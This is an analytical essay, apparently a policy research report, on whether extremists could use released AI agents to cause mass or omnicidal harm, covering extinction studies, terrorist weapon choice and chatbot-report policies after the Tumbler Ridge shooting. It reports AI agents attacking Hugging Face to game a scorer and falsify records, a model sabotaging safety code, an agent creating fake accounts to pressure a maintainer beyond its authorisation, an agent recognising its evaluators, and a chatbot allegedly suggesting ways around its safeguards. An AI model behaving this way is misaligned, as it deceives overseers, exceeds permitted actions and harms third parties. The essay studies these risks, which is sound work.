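The shared message board preserved knowledge after the agents that produced it had stopped. One agent found the board about ten hours after it started, received a file of research from an agent with the same task, and later assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents also set up automatic messages to report back after their own runs had ended. But when many runs finished on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and most stopped when their allotted work ended. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can coordinate,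 but it does little to show that they could survive a company's attempt to remove them.

### From software to physical harm

Breaking into a network doesn't kill anyone by itself, but an agent could harm people by interfering with computer-controlled machinery or by getting people to act for it. Attacks on machinery have happened, but the record is limited. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. Hospitals and water systems also depend on computers, so a worse attack could kill people. But operators can often switch to manual control, and equipment varies between sites, so an attack that works at one may fail at another.

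An agent that relied on people for physical work would face many of the same physical problems that defeated Aum, and it might be unable to tell whether its helpers had done the work properly. AI has become better at understanding physical tasks. The best score on an Epoch AI test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. This suggests that agents could give practical instructions, but interpreting a photograph of furniture is much easier than supervising laboratory work by people who don't know what they are making.

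The agent would also have to deceive its helpers or find some who shared its aim. Chatbots can be persuasive, and people already accept paid work from strangers online. No agent is known to have organised people into a lethal project by itself. There is much less evidence that agents can do this than that they can hack.

### Killing nearly everyone

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate manipulation. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one that would disprove it. People are hard to exterminate because they are numerous, live in many places and have many ways of surviving.

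RAND considered it unlikely that even a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter would kill everybody. Pathogens were a more plausible danger, but Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a plague that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places that someone would then have to reach.

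RAND's conclusion about the climate was less reassuring. The Sociable quotes the study as calling deliberate overheating of the planet "a true extinction threat", but the study also says it is unclear how AI would help bring this about. Overheating on the necessary scale could not happen by accident, and someone would have to hide the effort from human observers. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change among the unlikely routes to extinction. The two accounts are compatible if ConsumerAffairs meant ordinary climate change rather than deliberate overheating.

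RAND also found that, in any of these scenarios, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans. It would then have to survive without human maintenance for long enough to finish. RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible in the three scenarios unless an actor was intentionally seeking it. An omnicidal releaser would supply that intention, but the AI would still have to meet the other requirements.

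An agent would find it especially hard to keep running without human maintenance. Power stations, data centres and communication networks need people to run them. If the agent killed most of those people, its computers would start to fail while many survivors were still alive. An agent that killed everyone at once might avoid this problem, but one that had to hunt down the last survivors could not.

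A disaster that left 800,000 survivors would not count as extinction by RAND's standard, but it would be omnicide, and anyone except an efilist or a believer in total extinction might consider it a success. RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore less reassuring about mass death. The study also covers only three methods, chosen because they are the best understood, and an agent might find another. It is reasonable to doubt that one would, but the lack of a known method does not prove that none exists.

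*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) found that terrorists' ambition to destroy humanity had vastly exceeded their capability, but it described three possible routes to existential harm. Terrorists could cause such harm directly with an attack, "spoil" humanity's protection against another existential danger, or cause systemic harm that weakens societies and makes a later catastrophe more likely.

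An article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative on the same three routes concludes that each requires a rare combination of conditions. The indirect routes seem less demanding for a released agent, because it could damage a warning system or set two hostile governments against each other without having to kill billions of people itself. But it would depend on governments' decisions and on dangers it didn't control, so its releaser could not count on the result.

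Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote before agents could break into a defended network for $168, though *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023) notes that their analysis covered emerging technologies such as AI. Since they wrote, the gap between ambition and capability has probably narrowed for attacks on computers, but there is much less reason to think it has narrowed for killing people everywhere.

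### The releaser's alignment problem

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Most discussion of it concerns developers who want AI to be safe and helpful, but someone who released an agent to kill everyone would face the same technical problem with the opposite purpose. The agent would have to understand the goal as the releaser meant it and keep working towards it for months, despite errors, failed plans and people who tried to persuade it to stop.

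Developers deal with misunderstandings mostly by watching what a system does and correcting it. After release, nobody would be there to correct an agent that misread an instruction, wasted its money or decided after a week that it had finished. A sect that wanted its own members to survive would have to define in advance who counted as a member, including people who joined or left later. An efilist would have to specify which creatures can suffer, a question on which philosophers and biologists disagree.

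The releaser couldn't properly test the agent beforehand either. A rehearsal would have to take place in a simulation, and agents can sometimes tell when they are in one. In one experiment, AISI put an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. An agent that recognised a rehearsal might behave differently once released.

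Refusals pose a separate problem over a long project. If a model carries out 99 of every 100 harmful steps and its decisions are independent, it has only about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 steps without refusing. A single refusal need not end the project, since the agent could try another approach or pass the work to a copy. But refusals could also spread if one copy persuaded the others to stop.

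Researchers have measured how well agents keep a goal, but only over short periods. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents one goal and then put them under pressure to pursue another. Every model drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, about 700 times as many, and it reached its objective every time. Current agents can therefore hold a narrow technical goal for at least 15 hours when the goal has a clear end and nobody opposes them. A destructive goal that takes months would be a much harder test.

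### Does hostile talk amount to a goal?

Some experiments suggest that it may be easy to make an AI malicious. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or humanity. Yet when asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions chosen by the researchers, about 20 percent of its answers were hostile or harmful, while the original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the figure was about 6 percent.

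The model's behavior depended on the apparent intention behind the code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become hostile. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model trained to harm unsuspecting users may learn a more general tendency to behave badly.

Later work found the effect in other settings. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. Some of the models, even small open-weight ones, then gave hostile answers as much as 40 percent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI traced the effect partly to patterns inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona". They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore the model's good behaviour.

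These results should worry anyone who trains AI, but they would help an omnicidal releaser less than they might appear to. A model that is hostile in 20 percent of its answers behaves normally in the rest. If each decision were independent, the chance of ten hostile choices in a row would be about one in 10 million. The hostility is also unfocused, since praising a dictator, insulting a user and recommending a dangerous dose of medicine don't form a plan.

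A hostile model may also be disobedient. Betley and colleagues compared their hostile model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The hostile model still refused most harmful requests. The compliant model helped with far more of them but seldom gave hostile answers to ordinary questions. A releaser would need both willingness and consistency, and the experiments show that training can produce one without the other.

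The strongest evidence that such training can affect actions as well as talk comes from Anthropic. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made its conversation look acceptable, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. So neither hostile nor friendly talk is a good guide to what an agent will do. In both cases the behaviour appeared in some situations and not others, which falls far short of steadily pursuing one destructive aim.

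### Persistent agents with the wrong goal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far more persistent. They worked together for days, divided up the research and recruited newcomers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many joined despite recognizing that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly took part.

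This shows that an agent can recognise an action as wrong and still carry it out, which might encourage an omnicidal releaser. But nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible exercises, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their actions to check whether they had solved the exercise as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in falsifying the record.

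The agents thus worked hard to appear successful. If current training methods encourage this, a released agent might put its effort into producing evidence of progress, or decide that an easier task satisfied its instructions. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so the Hugging Face attack was not entirely unusual. A releaser who no longer had access to the agent would be in a worse position than OpenAI, which could at least read the records and stop the runs.

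More capable models may also understand and follow a releaser's wishes better. Companies are working to make agents reliable over long tasks, and anyone who downloaded a similar open-weight model would get some of that reliability. The releaser's alignment problem may therefore become easier without any work by the releaser.

### Doing more harm than intended

An agent can also do more damage than its releaser wanted. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. By most accounts he didn't mean to damage anything, but the program copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly until many of them stopped working. A common estimate is that it infected about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. A friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so overloaded that few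 people received them in time.

Unlike Morris's program, which could only follow the rules he had written, AI agents can invent new methods, including ones their users would have forbidden. During a routine AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had not authorised any of this, and says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. In separate simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

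An agent released to extort money from one company could also attack the company's suppliers, customers and anyone else whose computers seemed useful. If one of them ran a hospital or a power grid, people could die even though nobody meant to kill them.

More people want money, revenge or political change than want everyone dead, so this danger could easily be the larger one. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people release agents for some limited purpose for every person who releases one to kill everyone, and one in 500 of the limited releases goes too far and causes a catastrophe. There would then be two accidental catastrophes for every deliberate attempt at omnicide, and most of those attempts would probably fail. The accidents could still kill a great many people, but RAND's study gives some reason to think they would stop short of extinction, since none of its three scenarios plausibly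 led to extinction without someone trying to cause it.

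## Would a released AI agent suit them better than other weapons?

For almost every violent person or group, a released AI agent would be a worse choice than a gun or a bomb. It probably wouldn't work, nobody could call it back, and whoever released it might never get the credit. These drawbacks matter less to someone who wants everyone dead and doesn't want to survive. But even that person would usually do better to keep directing the agent, unless death, prison or a change of heart was likely to interrupt the work.

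### Why most attackers use guns and simple bombs

Attackers often get only one chance, so they have a strong reason to choose a method that has worked for others. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian (2026) expect AI to lower some barriers for extremists without transforming terrorism overnight. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, they explain that terrorist groups are often short of resources. According to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, this leads the groups to prefer affordable and reliable methods such as firearms, homemade bombs and vehicles.

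Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin write in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to livestreaming, but slow to adopt new ways of killing. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack America with "a few key strokes on the computer". By May 2026 nobody could confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, while attackers had turned to knives and vehicles.

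Researchers have tried to list what makes a weapon attractive. In 2007 Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed nine qualities whose initials spell MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies how technologies spread to violent people, later proposed that the most useful technologies are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable. Glazzard and colleagues note that nobody has tested either list against evidence.

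Today's AI agents have at least seven of Cronin's ten qualities. They are accessible, fairly cheap, transportable, concealable, multi-use, commercially available and customisable. But as a means of killing large numbers of people they are neither mature nor known to be effective, and the other qualities don't make up for a weapon that doesn't work. When a tool seems to offer something it can't do, designers call that a "false affordance". ChaosGPT is a good example, since it produced only two tweets when its user asked it to destroy humanity.

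Neither list includes whether the attacker can stop the weapon after using it. This hardly matters for guns and bombs, because their damage ends almost at once.

### Why some groups try something new

When terrorists innovate, they mostly copy or adapt something that already exists. Adam Dolnik (2016), in *Terrorist Innovation*, notes that the technologies they use are never completely new. Groups differ greatly in how much they experiment. In *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007), Dolnik compared four organisations to find out why. The four included Aum Shinrikyo, which experimented widely, and 17 November, a Greek left-wing group that used the same pistols in killings years apart.

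Rueben Dass, the researcher who doubts that AI will make attacks more successful, looks at causes inside and outside a group. The internal causes are the group's goals, leaders, ideology and technical skill, and the external ones include outside support, knowledge that passes between groups and worldwide trends in technology (Small Wars Journal, 2026). GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes groups as innovating when they have both the intention and the capacity.

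New methods also take practice. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes a typical course in which early experiments fail, users improve their methods and achieve a breakthrough, and the authorities respond with countermeasures. The Islamic State made its car bombs more lethal through trial and error. Their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died.

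Learning by trial and error is much harder with a released agent. Aum's members saw that a truck had caught fire and replaced it. Someone who has given up contact with an agent may never find out whether it failed, let alone why. Other people could learn from the failure only if investigators or journalists described it. A person who kept directing the agent would see each mistake and could try to correct it.

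### How the Islamic State took up AI

The Islamic State has adopted AI gradually, and its supporters have usually been ahead of its leaders. Broekaert and Clarke date the first experiments with AI-generated images to around 2023. In August 2023, an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. In 2024, supporters argued about whether a video with an AI-generated newsreader was religiously acceptable. The magazine of the group's Afghan branch has suggested using chatbots for tasks such as planning a modest fashion business. In June 2025, it declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the statement as a mistake.

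Broekaert and Clarke found supporters in online discussions trying to get help from chatbots with explosives and cyberattacks, but found no proof that this had led to an attack. They expect more attackers to use chatbots for advice. They treat AI-directed mass killing as a "gray swan", a less likely but foreseeable event that would have severe effects.

They also warn against assuming that terrorists will use a technology the way governments do. Some analysts dismissed early fears about terrorist drones because they imagined something like an American military drone, which the United States could easily destroy. The Islamic State adapted small drones instead. The first released agent to do serious harm might likewise be crude and attack something nobody had thought to protect.

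The Islamic State is only a rough guide to what omnicidal people would do, because it needs recruits, territory and religious approval. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman and Margolis, 2026) describes lone actors as one of the main threats in the United States. A lone actor has no leaders to persuade and could try a new technology sooner, though probably with less skill.

### Comparing the weapons

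The table compares six options for a small group without government help. The entries are rough judgements based on past cases. The entries for released agents are the least certain because nobody is known to have killed anyone with one.

| | Firearms and explosives | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Cyberattack directed by people | Released AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
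| Ease of obtaining | Easy in many countries | Hard | Hard | Close to impossible | Easy at a basic level | Easy for a weak agent; no known lethal one |
| Hands-on skill needed | Low to moderate | High | Very high | Very high | Moderate and falling | Low to start one |
| Possible reach | One site | One area | Worldwide in theory | One city per weapon | Many networks, few deaths so far | Worldwide in theory |
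| Reliability | High, especially for firearms | Low | Very low | Unknown | Moderate | Very low for mass killing |
| Chance of detection beforehand | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High | Low to moderate | Low on a private computer |
| Can the attacker recall it? | Until the attack starts | Not after release | Not after release | Not after use | Usually | No |
| Visible credit | Immediate | Immediate | Slow and uncertain | Immediate | Only if the attacker claims it | Slow and uncertain |

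A released agent's reach would be "worldwide in theory" only if it could take over machinery or recruit people on a huge scale, and there is hardly any evidence that it could.

Biological weapons are the closest comparison, because a contagious disease and an AI agent that copies itself could both spread without further help from the attacker, and nobody could call either back. Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded in 2023 that biotechnology was the only existing source of weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use by themselves to threaten humanity's existence. They ruled out a terrorist group using its own nuclear weapons because no group could plausibly get enough of them. Feltes (2021) notes that researchers usually consider chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism improbable because the weapons are hard to acquire.

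Few attackers seem to have wanted a weapon they couldn't control. Zanders (1999) explains in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that chemical and biological weapons can spread far beyond their targets. But most terrorists who used poisons or germs chose their victims and had an immediate purpose. In 1984 the Rajneesh cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant food to keep voters away from a local election. It made 751 people ill, then stopped when it realised the plan would fail. Aum was the only organisation Zanders knew of that had tried to obtain and use military chemical or biological agents on a large scale. The difficulty of making such weapons may explain this record just as well as a dislike of losing control.

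### An apocalyptic group that expects to survive

An apocalyptic group with chosen survivors needs a weapon that spares them. Members can choose where to use guns and bombs, but those weapons can't end the world. A released agent might in theory do far more damage, but the group would have to trust it not to harm the survivors.

Members of a group can accept losing control of an agent if they believe that God will protect them. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that some apocalyptic believers even accept the end of all physical life, because they expect to survive in another form. Such a group could see releasing an unstoppable agent as a way of leaving the outcome to God, much as Asahara looked to the 1990 election for a divine sign.

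Religious doctrine might not be much of an obstacle. GNET reports extensive theological debate about weapons of mass destruction but hardly any about drones, perhaps because groups like the Islamic State regard drones as mere tools. They might see AI agents the same way. The leader's character could matter more, since a guru like Asahara expects obedience and nobody can give orders to a released agent.

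A group might also release an AI because it thinks the AI shares its beliefs. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider the possibility that someone who wants to rule the world might release a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at all mental tasks, in the belief that it would carry out their ideology. An apocalyptic group could make the same mistake. Its members wouldn't see the release as losing control, because they would expect the AI to do what they wanted anyway.

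### A promortalist who wants a painless end for everyone

A promortalist who wants everyone to die quickly and painlessly has less reason than the others to mind losing control of an agent, because they don't want to protect any survivors and nobody would be left to give them credit. They might even prefer an agent that nobody can stop, because nobody could persuade them to call it off. The other weapons in the table are poor choices for this person because they would kill too few people and cause a great deal of pain.

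But the promortalist must also weigh the chance that a release would only partly succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent had a 1 percent chance of ending all suffering and a 99 percent chance of injuring millions of people before it failed. Promortalism alone doesn't determine whether someone would release it. A promortalist who cared mainly about people alive today would have to reject it, while one who expected enormous future suffering might accept even these odds.

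Knutsson worries that AI could fill space with new sentient beings, which would make releasing an agent a worse gamble for a promortalist. But not every promortalist chooses a method so carefully. Bartkus set off a bomb in Palm Springs even though he preferred a peaceful end to life.

### An ecological extremist who wants other species spared

An ecological extremist who wants humans gone needs a weapon that harms only humans. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal* that called for research on a virus to eliminate humanity and said it must be "absolutely species specific". They also quote Pentti Linkola, a Finnish activist who said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if millions of people would die, though that is well short of omnicide.

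Losing control of an agent would defeat the purpose of a releaser who wants to protect other species. The releaser could instruct it to do so, but nobody could correct it if it chose a method that poisoned land and water, or if it expanded the mines, power stations and data centres it needed to keep running.

Someone like Ted Kaczynski, who wanted industrial society to collapse without human extinction, might have slightly less to fear. An agent that wrecked computer networks would also damage the equipment it ran on, which might limit the damage it could do. But Kaczynski would have had to trust one of the most advanced products of the system he hated, and he couldn't have been sure the damage would stop where he wanted.

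### A nihilist who wants to be remembered

A nihilist who wants notoriety has much the same needs as a mass shooter and would probably choose the same weapons. A shooting makes the news within minutes, and there is usually little doubt about who did it. A released agent might do nothing for months, and investigators might blame any harm it then caused on a criminal gang or a foreign government. Announcing the release beforehand would secure the credit but also warn people to look for the agent.

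The exception is a release staged to get attention. The user behind ChaosGPT attracted press coverage around the world with an agent that achieved almost nothing. Someone else could release a weak agent with a murderous goal and boast about it, whether or not they expected it to work. Stunts like this may well be the most common kind of release. They would be mostly harmless at first, but the danger would grow as the agents available to pranksters became more capable. If such an agent killed people and made its releaser famous, others might copy the release, just as members of the True Crime Community copy school shooters.

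### Why not keep directing the agent?

A promortalist, or a believer who trusts God to choose the survivors, might accept losing control of an agent, but that isn't a reason to give up control. Anyone with an AI able to cause mass death would seem to do better by continuing to direct it, because they could correct its mistakes, pay for its computers and change the plan when defenders responded. Most people with such an AI would also want something other than everyone's death, such as money or power, and would need to keep control to get it.

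Research on terrorism has paid little attention to this choice. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) has a section on AI as an "uncontrolled weapon", which covers increasingly autonomous systems that might harm humanity but doesn't consider why an extremist would give up control on purpose.

A simple model shows when release would make sense. Let a be the chance each month that the attacker dies, goes to prison or gives up, and let T be the number of months the project takes. Suppose the agent would succeed with probability c if the attacker corrected it throughout, and with probability u if it worked alone. If a directed project fails whenever the attacker drops out, release offers the better chance only when:

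u / c > (1 − a)^T

If a is 5 percent, the right-hand side is 86 percent for a three-month project, 54 percent for a year and 29 percent for two years. For a one-year project, an unsupervised agent would have to be more than 54 percent as likely to succeed as a supervised one. Current agents are probably far below that for a destructive goal, since they can misread instructions or do an easier task instead.

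The model may even be too favourable to release. An agent doesn't necessarily stop when the police arrest the person directing it, and someone who still has control can give it up later. On this view, releasing the agent at the start would be foolish.

One reply is that the releaser may be unable to do it later. Many mass killers expect to die in their attacks, and a police raid may come without warning. Contact with the agent could also make arrest more likely. Broekaert and Clarke cite Jacob Shapiro's argument that terrorists have to communicate to organise well, but that doing so gives the police more evidence. Still, the prospect of arrest doesn't always push people to use a weapon. When Aum expected a raid in January 1995, it destroyed its nerve agents.

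A released agent might also outlast the person who started it, which would appeal to someone whose goal could take decades. But it could just as easily stop sooner, with no one to pay its bills or fix its problems.

The most convincing reply is that release takes less sustained effort. A person who directs an agent for a year has to keep wanting everyone dead all that time, even on days when life seems more bearable, while a person who releases one has to want it only until the agent is started. That makes release closer to Torres's doomsday button than any weapon that takes months of work to prepare and use.

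Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people with access to a capable agent each spend a few days of a given year wanting everyone dead, and another ten want it all year. If each of the ten directs an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.01. If the other 1,000 each release an agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance, their expected total is also 0.01. Releasing an agent could therefore be 100 times less likely to succeed than directing one and still account for half of the danger.

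The objection also depends on the attacker's supervision being helpful. Asahara's constant changes of plan hindered his scientists, and a lone actor who couldn't judge an agent's work might supervise no better. For such a person u could be close to c, so they would lose little by giving up control. A patient, technically skilled supervisor would lose much more, but few people are likely to combine those qualities with a wish to kill everyone.

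### What would change the ranking

In September 2023 Gary Ackerman told Stone that creating a malevolent AI and instructing it to destroy humanity remained "highly speculative". He said the necessary AI might be five or fifty years away, or might never exist. Agents have since become far better at hacking. But for someone who wants mass death, hacking ability matters less than whether an agent can cause lethal physical harm without willing human helpers. As long as it can't, a released agent would mainly disrupt computer systems, and biological weapons could kill more people, despite the skill they require.

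If agents could do such harm, a released agent might be the most attractive weapon for an omnicidal person, because starting one requires little skill and no accomplices. But agents that capable would make other weapons easier to obtain too. An agent that could run a laboratory, for example, could do much of the hands-on work that Aum's biologists failed at. The attacker would then have to decide whether to direct that work or leave it to the agent.

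Releasing an agent would also offer an attacker much less if the only models with the necessary abilities were closed ones, which their makers can shut down.

Further progress could favour either directing an agent or releasing it. More reliable agents would need less correction, which would bring u closer to c and favour release. Faster agents would favour directing, because the attacker would have less time to be caught or lose heart. At the same 5 percent monthly risk, a person has about a 99 percent chance of lasting through a one-week project. An omnicidal person would therefore have good reason to keep directing an agent that was fast but still unreliable. Release would make more sense if agents became reliable but still took years to achieve anything, and the person expected to be dead or in prison before the end.

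## What could stop them?

Governments discourage most crimes by threatening to punish them, but the threat does not deter someone who intends to die in the attack or would not mind going to prison. An attack that killed nearly everyone might also leave no court to try whoever was responsible.

Punishment can still deter the people an attacker depends on, such as chemical suppliers, cloud providers and accomplices, who usually want to stay alive and out of prison. But an attacker who accepts death has to be stopped in one of three other ways: finding potential attackers early, denying them the means, or limiting the damage if they act. Each also makes an attack more likely to fail, which may discourage people who don't fear punishment.

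### People who reveal their plans

Many mass killers reveal their intentions beforehand through threats, hints to friends or posts online. Specialists call this "leakage". The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 American school attacks from 1974 to 2000 and found that in about four-fifths of them at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning something. The study covered only attacks that happened, so it doesn't show how many people say such things and never act.

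Threat assessment teams try to use leakage to prevent attacks. When someone reports a worrying remark, a team with mental health and police expertise collects what relatives, teachers, employers and local officers know about the person. The team looks for signs that the person is moving towards an attack, such as a fixed grievance, research into past killings or attempts to get weapons. It may then arrange treatment, have guns removed from the home, keep watch on the person or ask for an arrest.

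Prevention usually fails because several people each know a little and nobody combines the information. Bartkus's relatives knew about his garage experiments before the Palm Springs bombing, and Japanese police had several separate clues about Aum. Threat assessment works whatever weapon a person has in mind, but it depends on that person revealing something, which a solitary efilist is less likely to do than an attention-seeker or a group that needs recruits.

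Some people now confide in chatbots instead of friends. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots offer vulnerable people validation and a quick plan of action, which she calls "facilitated fixation". Other users can see and report a threatening post on social media, but usually only the AI company can see a user's chatbot conversation. If the user has told nobody else, the company has to decide whether to call the police.

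### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and then five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. The case is relevant here because OpenAI had seen some of her violent conversations eight months earlier and had not told the police, though nothing made public suggests that she wanted humanity dead.

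In June 2025 Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but managers decided against it. At the time, OpenAI reported users only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had found no "credible and imminent planning". OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that victims' families dispute this in lawsuits, alleging that OpenAI's investigators had identified a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police.

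OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account, and she opened another. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it says it found the second account only after her name became public. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government complained that OpenAI's representatives attended a previously scheduled meeting with its officials the day after the shooting and didn't mention what the company knew. The representatives asked for a police contact the day after the meeting.

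A report to police in June 2025 might not have prevented the shooting. Police already had reasons for concern about Van Rootselaar. She had spent time in hospital against her will, and they had visited her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. They had also once taken guns from the home and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack. But from the conversations, police would have learned that she was imagining shootings, which might have led them to look at her again. Closing her account did not alert them, and she only had to open a new one.

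OpenAI has since lowered its threshold, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider the risk imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Canada's AI minister asked it to go further and recheck every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

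British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)), so the public account of what the company knew may be incomplete.

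### Should the law require companies to report users?

Canada's government has proposed a digital safety law, Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in late November 2026. The text published by Parliament would require a chatbot to end a conversation if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, if any, for contacting the police, and how often they do so. The chatbot rules do not expressly require companies to report users to the police, though later regulations could add measures.

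British Columbia's attorney general wants the Criminal Code changed as well, to hold AI companies accountable. Law professor Robert Diab thinks existing offences and the new bill would be enough, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

Others worry that companies will report too much. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, from the Canadian civil-liberties group JCCF, argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push companies to watch conversations more closely and pass more of them to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the legal scholar Michael Geist favors public rules about how companies handle dangerous conversations over a duty to report them. Publishing the rules would let outsiders judge whether a company's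 threshold was sensible, but it would not help with a case just below it.

### The false-alarm problem

Even an excellent screening system flags more harmless people than dangerous ones when dangerous people are very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people use chatbots and 100 of them are planning mass murder. A screen that catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would find 99 planners and produce about a million false alarms, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be dangerous.

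Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. If they were as accurate as the screen and their mistakes were independent of the screen's, about 1,000 innocent people and 98 planners would remain, so roughly one in 11 of the people still flagged would be a planner. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 167,000 hours, which a large company could staff. But reviewers would judge the same conversations as the screen, so they might make the same mistakes, such as taking a novelist or an angry teenager for a planner.

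The odds also improve if the screen looks for violence in general. If 100,000 users were planning serious violence, instead of 100 planning mass murder, about one in 11 flagged people would be a real planner before any review. A system designed for much more common crimes therefore probably has the best chance of finding an omnicidal person.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software flags accounts, trained staff read the surrounding conversation, and a smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation before anyone calls the police. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI has more than 800 million users, so at that rate it makes about one referral a year for every million of them. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier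 figure for comparison. The total also doesn't show how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous users the reviewers dismissed. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in 2027.

False alarms can do harm, since armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who was only writing fiction. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have often failed to respond properly to genuine warnings. People who fear a police visit may also stop discussing violent thoughts with anyone or anything that could steer them towards help.

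Some conversations go unmonitored. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business accounts, and OpenAI rarely examines what those accounts contain. One threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that, of about six recent cases involving chatbots, most concerned possible workplace violence.

### Refusals, bans and identity checks

Refusals are the easiest way to deny someone help. They probably stop impulsive people who give up easily, but tests by Tech Against Terrorism and GAO, and the experience of Boko Haram's AI units, show that persistent users often get around them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the chatbot allegedly suggested ways around its own safeguards.

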